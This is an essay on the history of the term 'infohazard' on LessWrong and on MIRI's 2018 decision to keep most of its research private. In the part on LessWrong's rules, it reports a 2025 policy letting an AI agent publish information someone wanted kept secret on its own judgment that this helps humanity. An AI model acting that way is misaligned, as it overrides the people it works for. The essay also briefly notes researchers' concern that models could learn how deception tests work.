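Pace thought criticism of the CDC was nothing like a pathogen design. His own household was deciding whether it was safe to buy groceries or accept packages, and needed to know how far to trust official advice. He also argued that institutions change most readily during a crisis. He conceded that people might die if they lost faith in the CDC and later ignored a quarantine, but said GiveWell had faced the same objection when it criticized charities that were saving lives. He thought GiveWell's criticism had saved many more lives by moving money to better charities.

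Pace also rejected the charge that the post's authors had acted recklessly on their own. This charge comes from the worry that when many people can each publish something, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. Pace said this wasn't a case where 95 percent of people thought publication was bad and 5 percent thought it was good.

The user replied that Pace had answered the wrong complaint. The user said the post contained factual errors and unreasonable criticisms, and advised people who knew nothing about the disease to stop listening to the CDC. The user wanted higher standards and had never claimed that the post threatened human survival. Another participant had taken the original objection to mean that the criticism might be true but shouldn't have appeared. The word "infohazard" probably added to this confusion, because Pace defended the freedom to publish dangerous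 truths while the user was complaining about mistakes.

Pace supported his decision with Bostrom's closing warning about convenient exceptions to norms of truthfulness. He read Bostrom as allowing an exception only for threats to human survival. Bostrom's typology sets no such threshold, and Pace didn't apply it consistently, since a pathogen that killed 1 percent of the population would fall well short of it. He also imagined removing advice on how to escape a quarantine, then added a note that he was no longer sure. Still, he used Bostrom's reasoning as well as his term, and that reasoning led him to leave the post alone.

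### The rules today

LessWrong's team lets members write about almost any topic on their personal pages and chooses which posts to show on the front page. It removes spam and obvious criminal activity, among other things. It also reserves the right, "to a very limited degree", to remove material that seriously threatens the site's values, mission and culture. When a member asked in 2019 what this meant, a moderator said the team would consider such a removal only in extremely rare cases, but didn't want to promise never to delete anything and then regret it. The team expected it could usually make a post "unlisted" instead, so that only people with a link would find it. Authors always keep access to what moderators remove.

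A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the vagueness is useful because hostile users would learn from a detailed list what the moderators don't know how to detect. But the vagueness also means that a careful author can't tell in advance what the team would consider too dangerous.

This is most noticeable for ideas that would make AI systems more powerful. Pace wrote in 2020 that he had spent a long time thinking about how to redesign the site so that members could discuss and vet such ideas in private. That September, Kosoy published a post called "Needed: AI infohazard policy", which appears on the wiki page with Bostrom's table. In November 2022 another member was still asking what the best current policy was. LessWrong appears to have no written rule defining which ideas about AI capabilities an author should withhold.

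The moderators have written much more about quality than about information hazards. In 2023 so many people were joining to talk about AI that the team announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. A draft explanation for people whose submissions were rejected listed ignoring well-known answers to their arguments as a common reason. LessWrong is therefore more likely to reject a newcomer's post about AI for being naive than for being dangerous.

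The only recent rule that deals directly with secrets favors publishing them. By April 2025, LessWrong's policy on text written by language models required a human to put substantial work into a post and vouch for it. The team made one exception, which let an AI agent post without a human if it had information that was not widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future, even if someone wanted the information kept secret. The exception was most likely to apply to an AI at or beyond the known frontier whose existence was not public. An agent unsure whether its information would do good or harm was to contact a moderator, as cautious human authors are also advised to do.

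In 2026 the team introduced labeled blocks for text written by a language model, mainly so that readers could trust the rest as a person's own testimony. Some authors worry that future models will train on their posts. A researcher might not want a model to learn how a test for deception works, for example. The 2025 policy did not address this, and LessWrong appears to have no written rule on keeping posts out of training data.

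## What did "infohazard" come to mean on LessWrong?

In Bostrom's typology, an information hazard is a risk, but LessWrong members usually use "infohazard" to mean something that poses a risk, such as an idea or a document. They have applied the word to at least four kinds of danger. Several members noticed the confusion and tried to clear it up, with limited success.

### Two definitions

Since Ruby rewrote it in April 2020, LessWrong's page has defined an information hazard as "some true information that could harm people", and another editor later added "other sentient beings". Bostrom called it a risk, which leads a reader to ask how likely the harm is and what might reduce it. If the information is itself the hazard, the obvious remedy is to keep it from people. The EA Forum's page, *Information hazard*, follows Bostrom more closely in calling it a risk.

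LessWrong's page also misstates Bostrom's view of how common information hazards are. In the original 2012 version, the LessWrong Wiki's *Information hazard*, Altair wrote that Bostrom considered them rare, and the sentence is still on the page. Bostrom had concluded that they are "ubiquitous, potentially serious, and often non-obvious". In his opening paragraph, he described people who openly favor obscurantism as rare. On Bostrom's view, it is unremarkable for something to pose an information hazard, because so much ordinary knowledge does. Describing such hazards as rare makes each one seem like an exceptional case that calls for exceptional treatment.

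Altair quoted only one class in full, the artificial intelligence hazard, which Bostrom had included mainly for comparison. Its danger comes from a clever program, not from anything a person learns.

### Aird's corrections

In February 2020 Michael Aird tried to clear up the confusion about the term in *What are information hazards?*, which he wrote for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk. He complained that people often used the term without defining it, that some misused it, and that many hadn't read Bostrom's 34-page paper. One reader was grateful for something short to link to, since people sent to the paper were unlikely to read it.

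Aird particularly wanted to correct the belief that an information hazard must harm the person who knows the information. Spoilers harm the person who learns them, but he thought the cases most worth worrying about endanger other people. He suggested "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard" for the narrower idea. He also repeated that the term covers only true information and that the harm can be trivial, although he told a commenter that he wouldn't bother using it for very small harms.

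Aird's remaining correction was that a hazard is only a risk. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. But he didn't want people to apply the label to all of biology, and he preferred "potential information hazard" where nobody had a specific reason to expect harm. A reader on the EA Forum liked this, because they had wondered whether all basic research would count, which would make the concept empty. The phrase is awkward, though, because Bostrom's definition already covers information that might spread and might then do harm.

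Aird seems to have made this mistake himself. In the version that Convergence Analysis posted on the EA Forum on February 5, writing such a paper could "be" an information hazard. The version he posted on LessWrong thirteen days later has "create" instead of "be".

### Four meanings

Many people use "infohazard" for knowledge that harms whoever has it. The standard example in Yudkowsky's *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (2022) is a spoiler for a book someone is halfway through, which that reader might pay a penny not to hear. Langford's deadly image also fits this meaning, as does Roko's basilisk, if it is dangerous at all.

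Others mean knowledge that helps someone do harm, whether from malice or incompetence, even if it doesn't harm the person who knows it. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, a February 2025 video script by Liu and Writer, gives the example of fentanyl. In the 1990s, someone anonymously published online a simpler way to make the drug, and illegal laboratories used it to produce much more.

People who work on AI safety often use "infohazard" to mean an idea that would make AI systems more powerful. Beren Millidge's *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a new technique that speeds up training a hundredfold. This meaning is close to Bostrom's development hazard, but Millidge, like most people who use the word this way, doesn't mention that class.

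Finally, the word can refer to anything that somebody wants to keep secret. Jessica Taylor's *Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept* (2021) describes two players of the computer game StarCraft, Alice and Bob. Alice is building an army of one kind of unit, and if Bob finds out, he can prepare for it. Bostrom's definition covers this because the information helps Bob harm Alice, but Taylor found it odd to call the information a hazard when Bob benefits from knowing it. Trade secrets are similar, and Liu and Writer count them as hazards.

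People have also stopped insisting that the information be true. In January 2023 members discussed ideas that would be "infohazardous if true" in the comments on *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a post by jimrandomh. One commenter replied that many infohazards are harmful even when false, and mentioned deliberate misinformation and the basilisk. The commenter linked to Bostrom's paper, even though it leaves such cases out.

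### Taylor's argument

Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in December 2021 that infohazards mostly arise when people's interests conflict. She used the distinction between mistake theory, which attributes bad outcomes to error, and conflict theory, which attributes them to opposing aims. She reasoned that if a community finds "infohazard" an important concept, that is some evidence that its members' interests conflict.

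Taylor went through 33 of Bostrom's classes of information hazard and judged 12 of them plainly adversarial. Another nine involved adversaries in some cases, possibly involved them, or depended on people wanting different things. Most of the remaining 12 required people to depart from the standard theory of rational choice, as moviegoers do when they'd rather not know the ending. Taylor admitted that this was weak evidence, since Bostrom's choice of examples might have been biased. Her labels are also debatable. For example, she called template hazards adversarial because Bostrom mentions competing firms in the nearby text, but he also gives the example of a bad role model.

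Her theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose an agent has to choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *w*, and values each result at *u*(*w*, *a*). The best she can expect is

max over *a* of Σ P(*w*) *u*(*w*, *a*), summing over every *w*.

If she makes an observation *o* before choosing, she can expect

Σ P(*o*) × [max over *a* of Σ P(*w* | *o*) *u*(*w*, *a*)], with the outer sum over every *o*.

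The observation can't lower her expected result, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to her in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 50 percent, she carries the umbrella and gets 6. With a perfect forecast, she gets 10 on dry days and 6 on wet ones, an average of 8. True information can still mislead her on a particular occasion.

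This holds only if nobody else changes their behavior because of what she knows, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's example of blackmail. Taylor made a similar point about Bostrom's "knowing-too-much hazards".

Taylor then looked for a case in which information hurts people who all want the same thing. Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. They know of only one nearby shop, Carol's, so both will go there. If they see a billboard for Derek's shop, which is equally good, they may go to different places. Taylor wasn't satisfied with this example, because the billboard helps them if Derek's shop is clearly better, and they ignore it if the shop is clearly worse.

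She concluded that people should be suspicious of anyone who withholds information from them for their own good. Cult leaders do this, and their followers can't check whether the secrecy is justified because they lack the information they would need. The nearest corporate example she knew was a large technology company that didn't let its engineers read the GDPR, the European privacy law, and instead had lawyers read it and give them guidelines. She thought that even this company was partly protecting itself, since its engineers might one day have to testify.

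Yudkowsky replied that there was already a word for information that benefits one person at another's expense, and "that word is 'secret'". He wanted a technical term for the rarer case in which knowledge harms the person who has it, or harms a group whose members all have it. In an example from his Harry Potter fan fiction, wizards would be worse off as a group if they all knew how to make antimatter. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition includes secrets. She added that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had often used "infohazard" there for potentially dangerous technological secrets, which she had no reason to think would harm the people who knew them.

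Another reader pointed out that people with the same goals might harm each other because they have different beliefs. Taylor agreed, but said that such differences, especially when they are hard to test, have largely the same effects as different goals. She may have conceded more than she intended, because a researcher who publishes a dangerous result may want to survive as much as anyone but underestimate the danger, in which case the remedy is evidence and argument. Taylor's list of 33 also leaves out development hazards, which Bostrom defined as independent of any existing competition. That class comes closest to the Singularity Institute's old worry about careless AI builders, so her count is a poor guide to the cases that mattered most to MIRI.

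### "Exfohazard"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on July 15, 2022. He wanted people to keep the word "infohazard" for information about which a person would say, "Don't tell me that", and to stop using it for secrets such as a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. An average person who learned that secret might well benefit, since she could sell it or conquer somewhere, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. He worried that the word had acquired "strange and mystical connotations" and would carry them over to ordinary dangerous secrets.

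This was narrower than what he had told Taylor seven months earlier, when he wanted one term for harm to the knower and harm to a group. For the group case he first favored "sociohazard", which someone had suggested on Facebook. He later preferred "outfohazard", from the LessWrong member shminux, and then noticed that he kept mentally changing it to "exfohazard".

Many readers objected. Some thought Bostrom's paper had settled the meaning and that redefining the word would cause more confusion. One thought Yudkowsky had assigned the words the wrong way around, because dangers to everybody come up more often and should keep the familiar name. Another said that people in biodefense still used the broad meaning. This reader had once proposed "cognitohazard", a term from horror fiction, for harm to the knower, but admitted that it hadn't caught on. Nearly six months after Yudkowsky's post, a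 member said they still mostly heard the old usage.

Some people who write about AI risk did adopt the term "exfohazard." Thane Ruthenis used it in the titles of two posts, in December 2022 and December 2023. The later post, *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, asks researchers to keep quiet about ideas that their colleagues consider dangerous, even if they disagree. Ruthenis saw that a stranger could abuse this rule by declaring birds an exfohazard and forbidding anyone to mention them again. He therefore exempted anything a person already knew or later discovered independently, so telling someone a dangerous idea would not make them more likely to spread it.

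Others used the word with some embarrassment. A note added to *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* withdrew some earlier advice against publishing, because the writer had been too new to the field to judge how "exfohazardous" a piece of research was. A commenter on *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use* suggested talking about "trade secrets" instead to people who found the idea of exfohazards preposterous. The post's author had more or less given up on persuading such people.

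By 2025 "exfohazard" was still in use but had not replaced "infohazard". Liu and Writer credit the newer word to Yudkowsky, but they treat exfohazards as one kind of infohazard, whereas he had wanted to separate the two words. They place exfohazards alongside "direct" hazards and those that spoil a state of mind, a division they take from a 2020 lecture by Sandberg.

### Is a dangerous idea usually a good one?

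Millidge thought people in AI safety called ideas infohazards far too readily. He would accept the label only with strong evidence that an idea worked on real systems at scale and advanced AI more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The idea should also be unknown to machine-learning researchers and have no value for safety. Few ideas would meet this standard, and nobody could call one an infohazard before testing it.

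Millidge had heard people describe ideas as extremely infohazardous. In his experience, when he finally learned what the idea was, it had already been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. People who think an idea is dangerous have little reason to check whether it is new, and they can't ask outsiders whether it is any good. Calling it dangerous also makes them look brilliant and responsible. Millidge compared them to socialists at a party who all say they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start one.

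Millidge also wrote that access to infohazardous projects became a sign of status inside organizations, and that leaders could avoid questions by saying their reasons were too dangerous to share. Bostrom's paper had already quoted a similar complaint by Kantrowitz about government secrecy. Millidge described what he had seen but did not name organizations or count cases, so it is hard to know how common these problems were.

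Millidge's essay reached LessWrong that December through the post *The problem with infohazards as a concept*. The poster changed the title after a reader objected that Millidge was criticizing the concept's overuse, not the concept itself. Ruthenis defended the concept. He argued that most scientific work is done by many people but often depends on a few compact ideas, and that leaking one could let other researchers advance AI by routine effort.

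The argument then turned to Claude Shannon, who published his theory of information in 1948. One member thought nobody else had been close to Shannon's central results, and noted that Richard Hamming, who shared an office with him, invented the first efficient error-correcting code soon afterward. Others replied that engineers had only just acquired digital computers that could use such codes and would soon have found them anyway. Keeping one idea secret might delay a field by years if Shannon's case is typical, but if the skeptics are right, it would gain little time and deprive the author of criticism.

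### A rough count

LessWrong's list of posts about information hazards had 58 entries in August 2026, which is a crude measure of how often members wrote about the subject.

| Year | Posts on the list | Titles with "infohazard", "information hazard" or "exfohazard" |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 9 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 7 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 13 | 5 |
| 2023 | 13 | 3 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 |
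| 2026, to August | 0 | 0 |

These totals include variants such as "bioinfohazards" and "infohazardous". None of the 58 titles names any of Bostrom's classes. The classes do appear in the posts themselves, but mainly where someone, such as Aird or Taylor, is explaining his paper.

The list undercounts the word's use, perhaps badly. Members choose which posts to list, and they added some of the oldest posts years after publication. The list omits comments, where much of the discussion took place, and posts that use the word only in passing. Aird and his colleagues wrote several of the posts from 2020, which inflates that year's count. The drop after 2023 might mean that people lost interest, or only that they stopped labeling posts. The absence of Bostrom's classes from the titles is more informative, because members often put "infohazard" in a title and could have used a more exact term if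 they had found one helpful.

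## Why did MIRI stop publishing most of its research in 2018?

MIRI's leaders had come to believe that publishing slowed their researchers down, and that ideas meant to make AI safe might also help people build it sooner. On November 22, 2018, they announced that most of the institute's results would stay private. They gave five reasons, three of which would apply even to harmless research. By then MIRI had been publishing less and less for almost two years.

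### What the policy covered

Soares (2018), who announced the policy as MIRI's executive director, called it "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". The usual reason for release would be that staff expected a specific benefit to safety. Most research groups, by contrast, need a reason to withhold a result.

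Several staff members wrote parts of the text, and Soares endorsed all of it. He said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, not to give an argument that should persuade every rational person in his position.

Soares was firmest about withholding the details of a research program that MIRI had begun in 2017, and he did not describe any algorithm or experiment from it. The program grew out of ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a huge set of numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting system may work well, but people can't easily tell from the numbers how it works or what it aims at. MIRI wanted a foundation for AI that would be as widely useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also wanted to understand parts of thinking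 well enough to build them in a form people could inspect, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Researchers in MIRI's older program, Agent Foundations, did mathematical work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, are smaller than that world and have to reason about themselves. Some of this work stayed public. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had just written an introduction to it, "Embedded Agency". MIRI's *November 2018 newsletter* (2018), published four days after the announcement, listed new posts on decision theory alongside the news about nondisclosure.

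Officially, the policy extended beyond the new program. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says the institute had adopted nondisclosure for its "research overall". Early in 2018, Garrabrant had predicted how much progress the public research would make in five areas that year. He left out work that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, according to *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). More of the year's research turned out to be private than he had expected, and public progress fell short of his predictions in three of the five areas. MIRI warned that these results were not a good guide to its overall progress.

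Researchers could also arrange exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who later joined MIRI, agreed with the institute that his research would stay public by default. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI funded, wrote that the policy did not directly affect her.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's decision as the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about openness. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online before peer review. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, also had doubts about this openness, and had written in its charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step would be useful if only because other people could see what came of it.

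### The first version, in 2017

MIRI announced a smaller version of the policy in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017. It said it would explore some very preliminary ideas and keep them private at least until late that year, because it was unsure how much they might also help people build AGI. Publishing them might bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time to make it safe. Keeping the ideas private would also spare researchers from weighing the safety of each new result.

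MIRI's staff had recently become more worried that AGI might arrive soon. On average, they thought an earlier arrival was moderately more likely than they had a year or two before, though they still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built AGI by, say, 2035. One reason for the change was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance.

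In a footnote, MIRI supported a similar norm for other research groups. It said they should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of publishing anything that might hasten AGI, and when sufficiently unsure, keep it private unless they had strong reasons to share it. MIRI also noted that writing up results takes researchers' time, but said the benefits of writing would often outweigh this.

MIRI planned to decide that autumn whether to move projects back to the public side. Instead, it increasingly withheld results from early 2017 on, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). By November 2018, Soares listed the wish to work quickly as the first reason, and he discussed the effort of explaining things to outsiders in the main text, when it had earlier been in a footnote. The order of a list is weak evidence of motives, but concern about AI capabilities seems to have started the policy, and arguments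 about speed and focus seem to have then helped extend it.

### Haste, half-formed ideas and exposition

Soares thought AGI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if developers reached it through brute force and methods they couldn't interpret. Many people at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. They wanted to clear up the basic questions about alignment before anyone built AGI, and writing papers took time away from that work.

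He called this kind of work deconfusion, which he explained as making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and whether subtracting infinity from both sides would give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out better concepts that he could learn.

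Soares believed that people often can't approach one such confusion until they have settled another. He also thought that small communities had often made the important advances, and that their ideas spread quickly once coherent. If he was right, MIRI would gain little from early publicity.

Soares's second reason was that outsiders couldn't do much with half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work at the time to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism, which were guided by intuitions Faraday couldn't express mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations, and Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, is a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.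 Machine-learning researchers didn't use it, and MIRI hadn't expected them to. Soares had also met many people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had done the work.

But the history of Faraday and Maxwell can also support publication. As Soares tells it, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. He couldn't have done this if Faraday had kept his notes private until they were clear. Most readers will get nothing from a confused notebook, but its author may not know in advance who will. Soares partly allowed for this by inviting outsiders working on the same problems to get in touch or join MIRI, though he admitted that secrecy would make it harder to collaborate with them.

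Soares also wanted to free researchers from the work of explaining and defending ideas to a wide audience. He wrote that people don't notice how much attention they give to what others will think until they spend a long time in a closed room, where they've promised themselves that nothing they say will get out soon. Startup founders had told similar stories about working in "stealth mode", before they announced a product. Early scientific work had often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating their thoughts into other people's terms.

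He didn't consider the gain in attention a major reason on its own, but it was the reason that most impressed Ben Pace of LessWrong. Bensinger (2018) had linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and Pace replied by quoting a long passage by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Grothendieck credited his originality to the years from 1945 to 1948, when he worked alone and learned not to depend on what other mathematicians thought. Pace concluded that MIRI's decision was "quite sensible", but he thought the same policy would be very bad for anyone trying to build up the field.

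Grothendieck's years of working alone are better evidence for solitude than for secrecy, because a mathematician can ignore everyone for three years and then publish. Writing can also improve an idea. Soares acknowledged that the researchers became less confused while writing the logical induction paper.

### Could work on alignment speed up AI?

Soares thought it might, and he used two analogies to explain why it was hard to tell in advance.

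Interval arithmetic is a way of keeping track of rounding errors. Computers usually store a number as a single approximate value, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer instead stores a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows the true value lies between them. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method took careful thought to invent, but it doesn't make calculations faster, so its inventor would run no risk of speeding up AI. If MIRI's research produced a similar way to make AI safer without making it more powerful, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible.

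A successful theory of alignment might instead resemble probability theory. Probability theory can't by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. But ideas from probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning. If other researchers could similarly use a theory of alignment to build more powerful systems, it was "much less clear" to Soares that publishing it would do good.

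Soares didn't say which outcome was more likely. He called the second plausible, pointed out that deep scientific insights have often had unexpected uses, and concluded that MIRI should be cautious and might have to delay releases for a very long time. Researchers would have to treat many insights near alignment as possibly useful for capabilities "until proven harmless". Nobody could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because Soares also thought it very hard to know what might follow from an insight five or ten years later. The policy itself didn't require such proof, and staff could release a result if they expected it to help safety enough.

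Probability shows that abstract ideas can have powerful uses, but it is a poor guide to how soon those uses will arrive. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the basis of probability theory in 1654, more than three centuries before computers could reliably recognize cats. In the meantime, the theory was useful in insurance, medicine and physics. Suppressing it to prevent dangerous machines would have done enormous harm, centuries before anyone could have built them.

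The worry applies more to MIRI's new research than to its older theory. A new foundation for optimization as widely applicable as gradient descent might well interest people who wanted more powerful AI, even though MIRI wasn't trying to make it faster or more efficient. A post on a decision theory puzzle was less likely to interest them. This may be why some of the older work stayed public, although Soares didn't give that explanation.

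If AGI is close, MIRI has to hurry, but publishing its ideas is also less dangerous, because they have little time to influence how anyone builds AI. Soares wrote that a leak of useful concepts would matter less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI. But people at MIRI disagreed about how soon it would arrive, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was very close.

Waiting also let MIRI decide later which findings to develop and whether to share them with the public, with other closed safety groups or only with people it trusted. But Soares noted that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its results, and the more likely they were to waste effort finding the same things independently.

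### Having the idea before judging it

Soares's last reason was that researchers were limiting their own thinking. Many of them knew that an insight about alignment might help someone build dangerous AI, so they shied away from ideas they hadn't checked for danger. They usually hadn't checked, because checking took a lot of effort. Soares said that he avoided such ideas himself. He feared that researchers were avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the deep ideas they were looking for.

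As a remedy, MIRI had set up "closed" retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that no idea would leave without the active support of all those present and a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. Under the new policy, they could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and consider the danger only if someone wanted to publish it. Soares wrote that this had helped even when the fears later looked "paranoid or silly".

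The reports are plausible but weak evidence. Soares didn't say how many retreats MIRI held, how many people took part or what they produced. The participants knew what the closed rooms were for and worked for an institute that already favored secrecy. A retreat also removes email, visitors and ordinary chores, so people might have felt freer at an open one too. An idea that comes easily in a closed room may also be a bad one. A fairer test would have compared closed and open retreats, with the results judged by someone who didn't know which kind of retreat had produced them.

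MIRI may also have created part of the problem. Soares wrote that the institute encouraged its researchers to adopt a "conservative security mindset". People who have learned to suspect every insight will be relieved when they can stop for a while. Their relief shows that the fear was a burden, but not whether the ideas were dangerous. David Manheim, replying to Pace, recognized the same burden from his work on biosecurity, where people avoided talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks in case they gave attackers ideas. He agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

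Kosoy dealt with the difficulty in the opposite way. She wrote that she didn't pursue research she thought would increase risk, so she could publish most of what she did. Soares was trying to prevent this kind of self-restraint. Kosoy's approach is safer if a researcher can recognize dangerous topics early, but if she can't tell dangerous ideas from useful ones until much later, she may give up good ideas along with bad ones.

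Of the five reasons, only the chance that alignment research will advance capabilities depends on the ideas actually being dangerous. The relief of postponing judgment depends on researchers fearing this outcome, whether or not they are right. Haste, the low value of unfinished ideas and freedom from writing explanations would be reasons for a group studying something harmless to put off writing papers.

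But those three reasons don't justify much secrecy. A group that only wants to save time can post rough notes or let its members talk to anyone they like. Donald Hobson, another LessWrong commenter, suggested that MIRI could put rough scraps online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that they were safe, because dedicated readers would study them despite their roughness. The wish to work unobserved might justify keeping an idea private for some months, but it can't explain why the policy allowed for "potentially very long delays" or for sharing a finished result only with selected groups. Those parts of the policy rested on the fear of hazardous knowledge.

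### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five costs of the policy:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's latest insights.
- Visitors and outside scholars would give MIRI less useful feedback, because they would see less of its work.
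- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would itself cost effort and strain relationships.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to reduce the first, and he wasn't very worried about the second because he thought outsiders were getting little from the research anyway. MIRI would probably suffer the other three "in full". He still expected the policy to speed up the research significantly. MIRI (2020) reported two years later that the new directions had "largely failed", though that alone doesn't show that openness would have worked better.

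Recruiting was awkward because Soares was also using the announcement to hire engineers, and he had to ask them to join a project he wouldn't describe. One remedy was a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops where programmers could discuss AI risk with MIRI's staff. MIRI ran eight in 2018, and one participant from that year joined full-time.

Hobson thought Soares had overlooked people who weren't researchers yet. A student who might join MIRI in five years could prepare by reading its work, and would arrive already thinking about the problems in the right way. The workshops couldn't replace this, since MIRI admitted only people it thought were probably good enough to hire. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI does. He said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, although he understood the policy and thought it might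 be beneficial.

Duplication isn't always a waste. John Maxwell noted in the same discussion that NASA has had three teams write the same program independently and then used the majority answer, because the three versions are unlikely to share a bug. He thought AI safety might benefit from several independent teams for the same reason. Secrecy helps keep teams independent, but it also meant that nobody outside MIRI could compare their work with its unreleased results, as NASA can with its three programs.

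Soares also cited these drawbacks to explain why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. Before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought prominent AI researchers together to discuss safety, few organizations were trying to persuade the field to take AI risk seriously, and MIRI had to put much of its effort into outreach. By 2018 other groups were doing outreach, and Soares thought MIRI was better suited to research.

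Money had also become less of a constraint. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times what it had raised in 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42 percent of the donations were in cryptocurrency, whose price soared that year. With so much in reserve, MIRI could show donors less for a while. This explanation for the timing is convincing, but it also means that MIRI adopted the policy when it had the money to do so. Soares didn't claim that the ideas had suddenly become more dangerous, though the new research may have been more dangerous.

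### Earlier caution at MIRI

MIRI had checked its ideas for danger long before 2018. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. She wrote that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it contained only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done "something similar" with timeless decision theory, which she considered an even more extreme example.

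Salamon mentioned this while describing how strange MIRI would look to someone who didn't understand deconfusion. She didn't say who had done the checking, what they had looked for or how long it took. Her wording about timeless decision theory could refer to MIRI's excitement or to its caution. If she did mean that MIRI had checked the theory for danger, the practice may be as old as Bostrom's draft, since Yudkowsky had described the theory on LessWrong by January 2010. MIRI eventually published in both cases. Someone who later reviewed AI safety groups for donors also knew of a result that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish, for reasons similar to those of 2018.

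*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what an organization would need to build AGI responsibly. MIRI posted the essay on May 30, 2022, with reminders throughout that it was a document from 2017. A fundraising appeal from December 2017 supports that date, because in it MIRI (2017) said that an adequate project would need "strong opsec, research closure, trustworthy command" and several other qualities, including a commitment to the common good. Opsec, or operational security, means protection against spies and leaks, and research closure means keeping findings inside the project.

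MIRI wanted such a project to be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. It knew of no project that met all the conditions. MIRI didn't explain in the appeal how closure would help, but presumably a project that published its methods would soon lose its lead. Its leaders therefore already considered closed research a normal part of building AGI responsibly when they closed most of their own. MIRI wasn't building AGI, so it had no such lead to protect. It hoped to share its insights with the groups that might build AGI, and the 2018 policy allowed this.

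The essay stayed private for about five years, apparently because of trouble revising it rather than because it was dangerous. Bensinger explained in the comments that the staff had long wanted to release it but had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked. He finally suggested publishing the draft almost unedited, and Yudkowsky agreed.

### Did the policy come from Bostrom?

The announcement's argument about capabilities concerns what Bostrom called a development hazard, the danger that progress in a field will create harmful capabilities. Bostrom had named the foundations of probability theory as one of the harmless-looking fields that might contribute to AI. But Soares never uses the terms "development hazard", "information hazard" or "infohazard" in the announcement or its footnotes. He does call smarter-than-human AI "hazardous", but he is describing the AI itself, not information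 about how to build it.

The shared example of probability is weak evidence that Soares drew on Bostrom. MIRI's best-known recent result was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, so Soares could easily have thought of the example without Bostrom.

Soares did draw on Bostrom's other work. He twice mentioned *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, as a clear account of ideas that had once been confused. He also wrote that MIRI would consider "differential technological development" when it chose which findings to pursue. Bostrom introduced that phrase in 2002 for the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This strategy fits MIRI's problem better than the typology, which only names the danger and doesn't give a research group anything to aim for.

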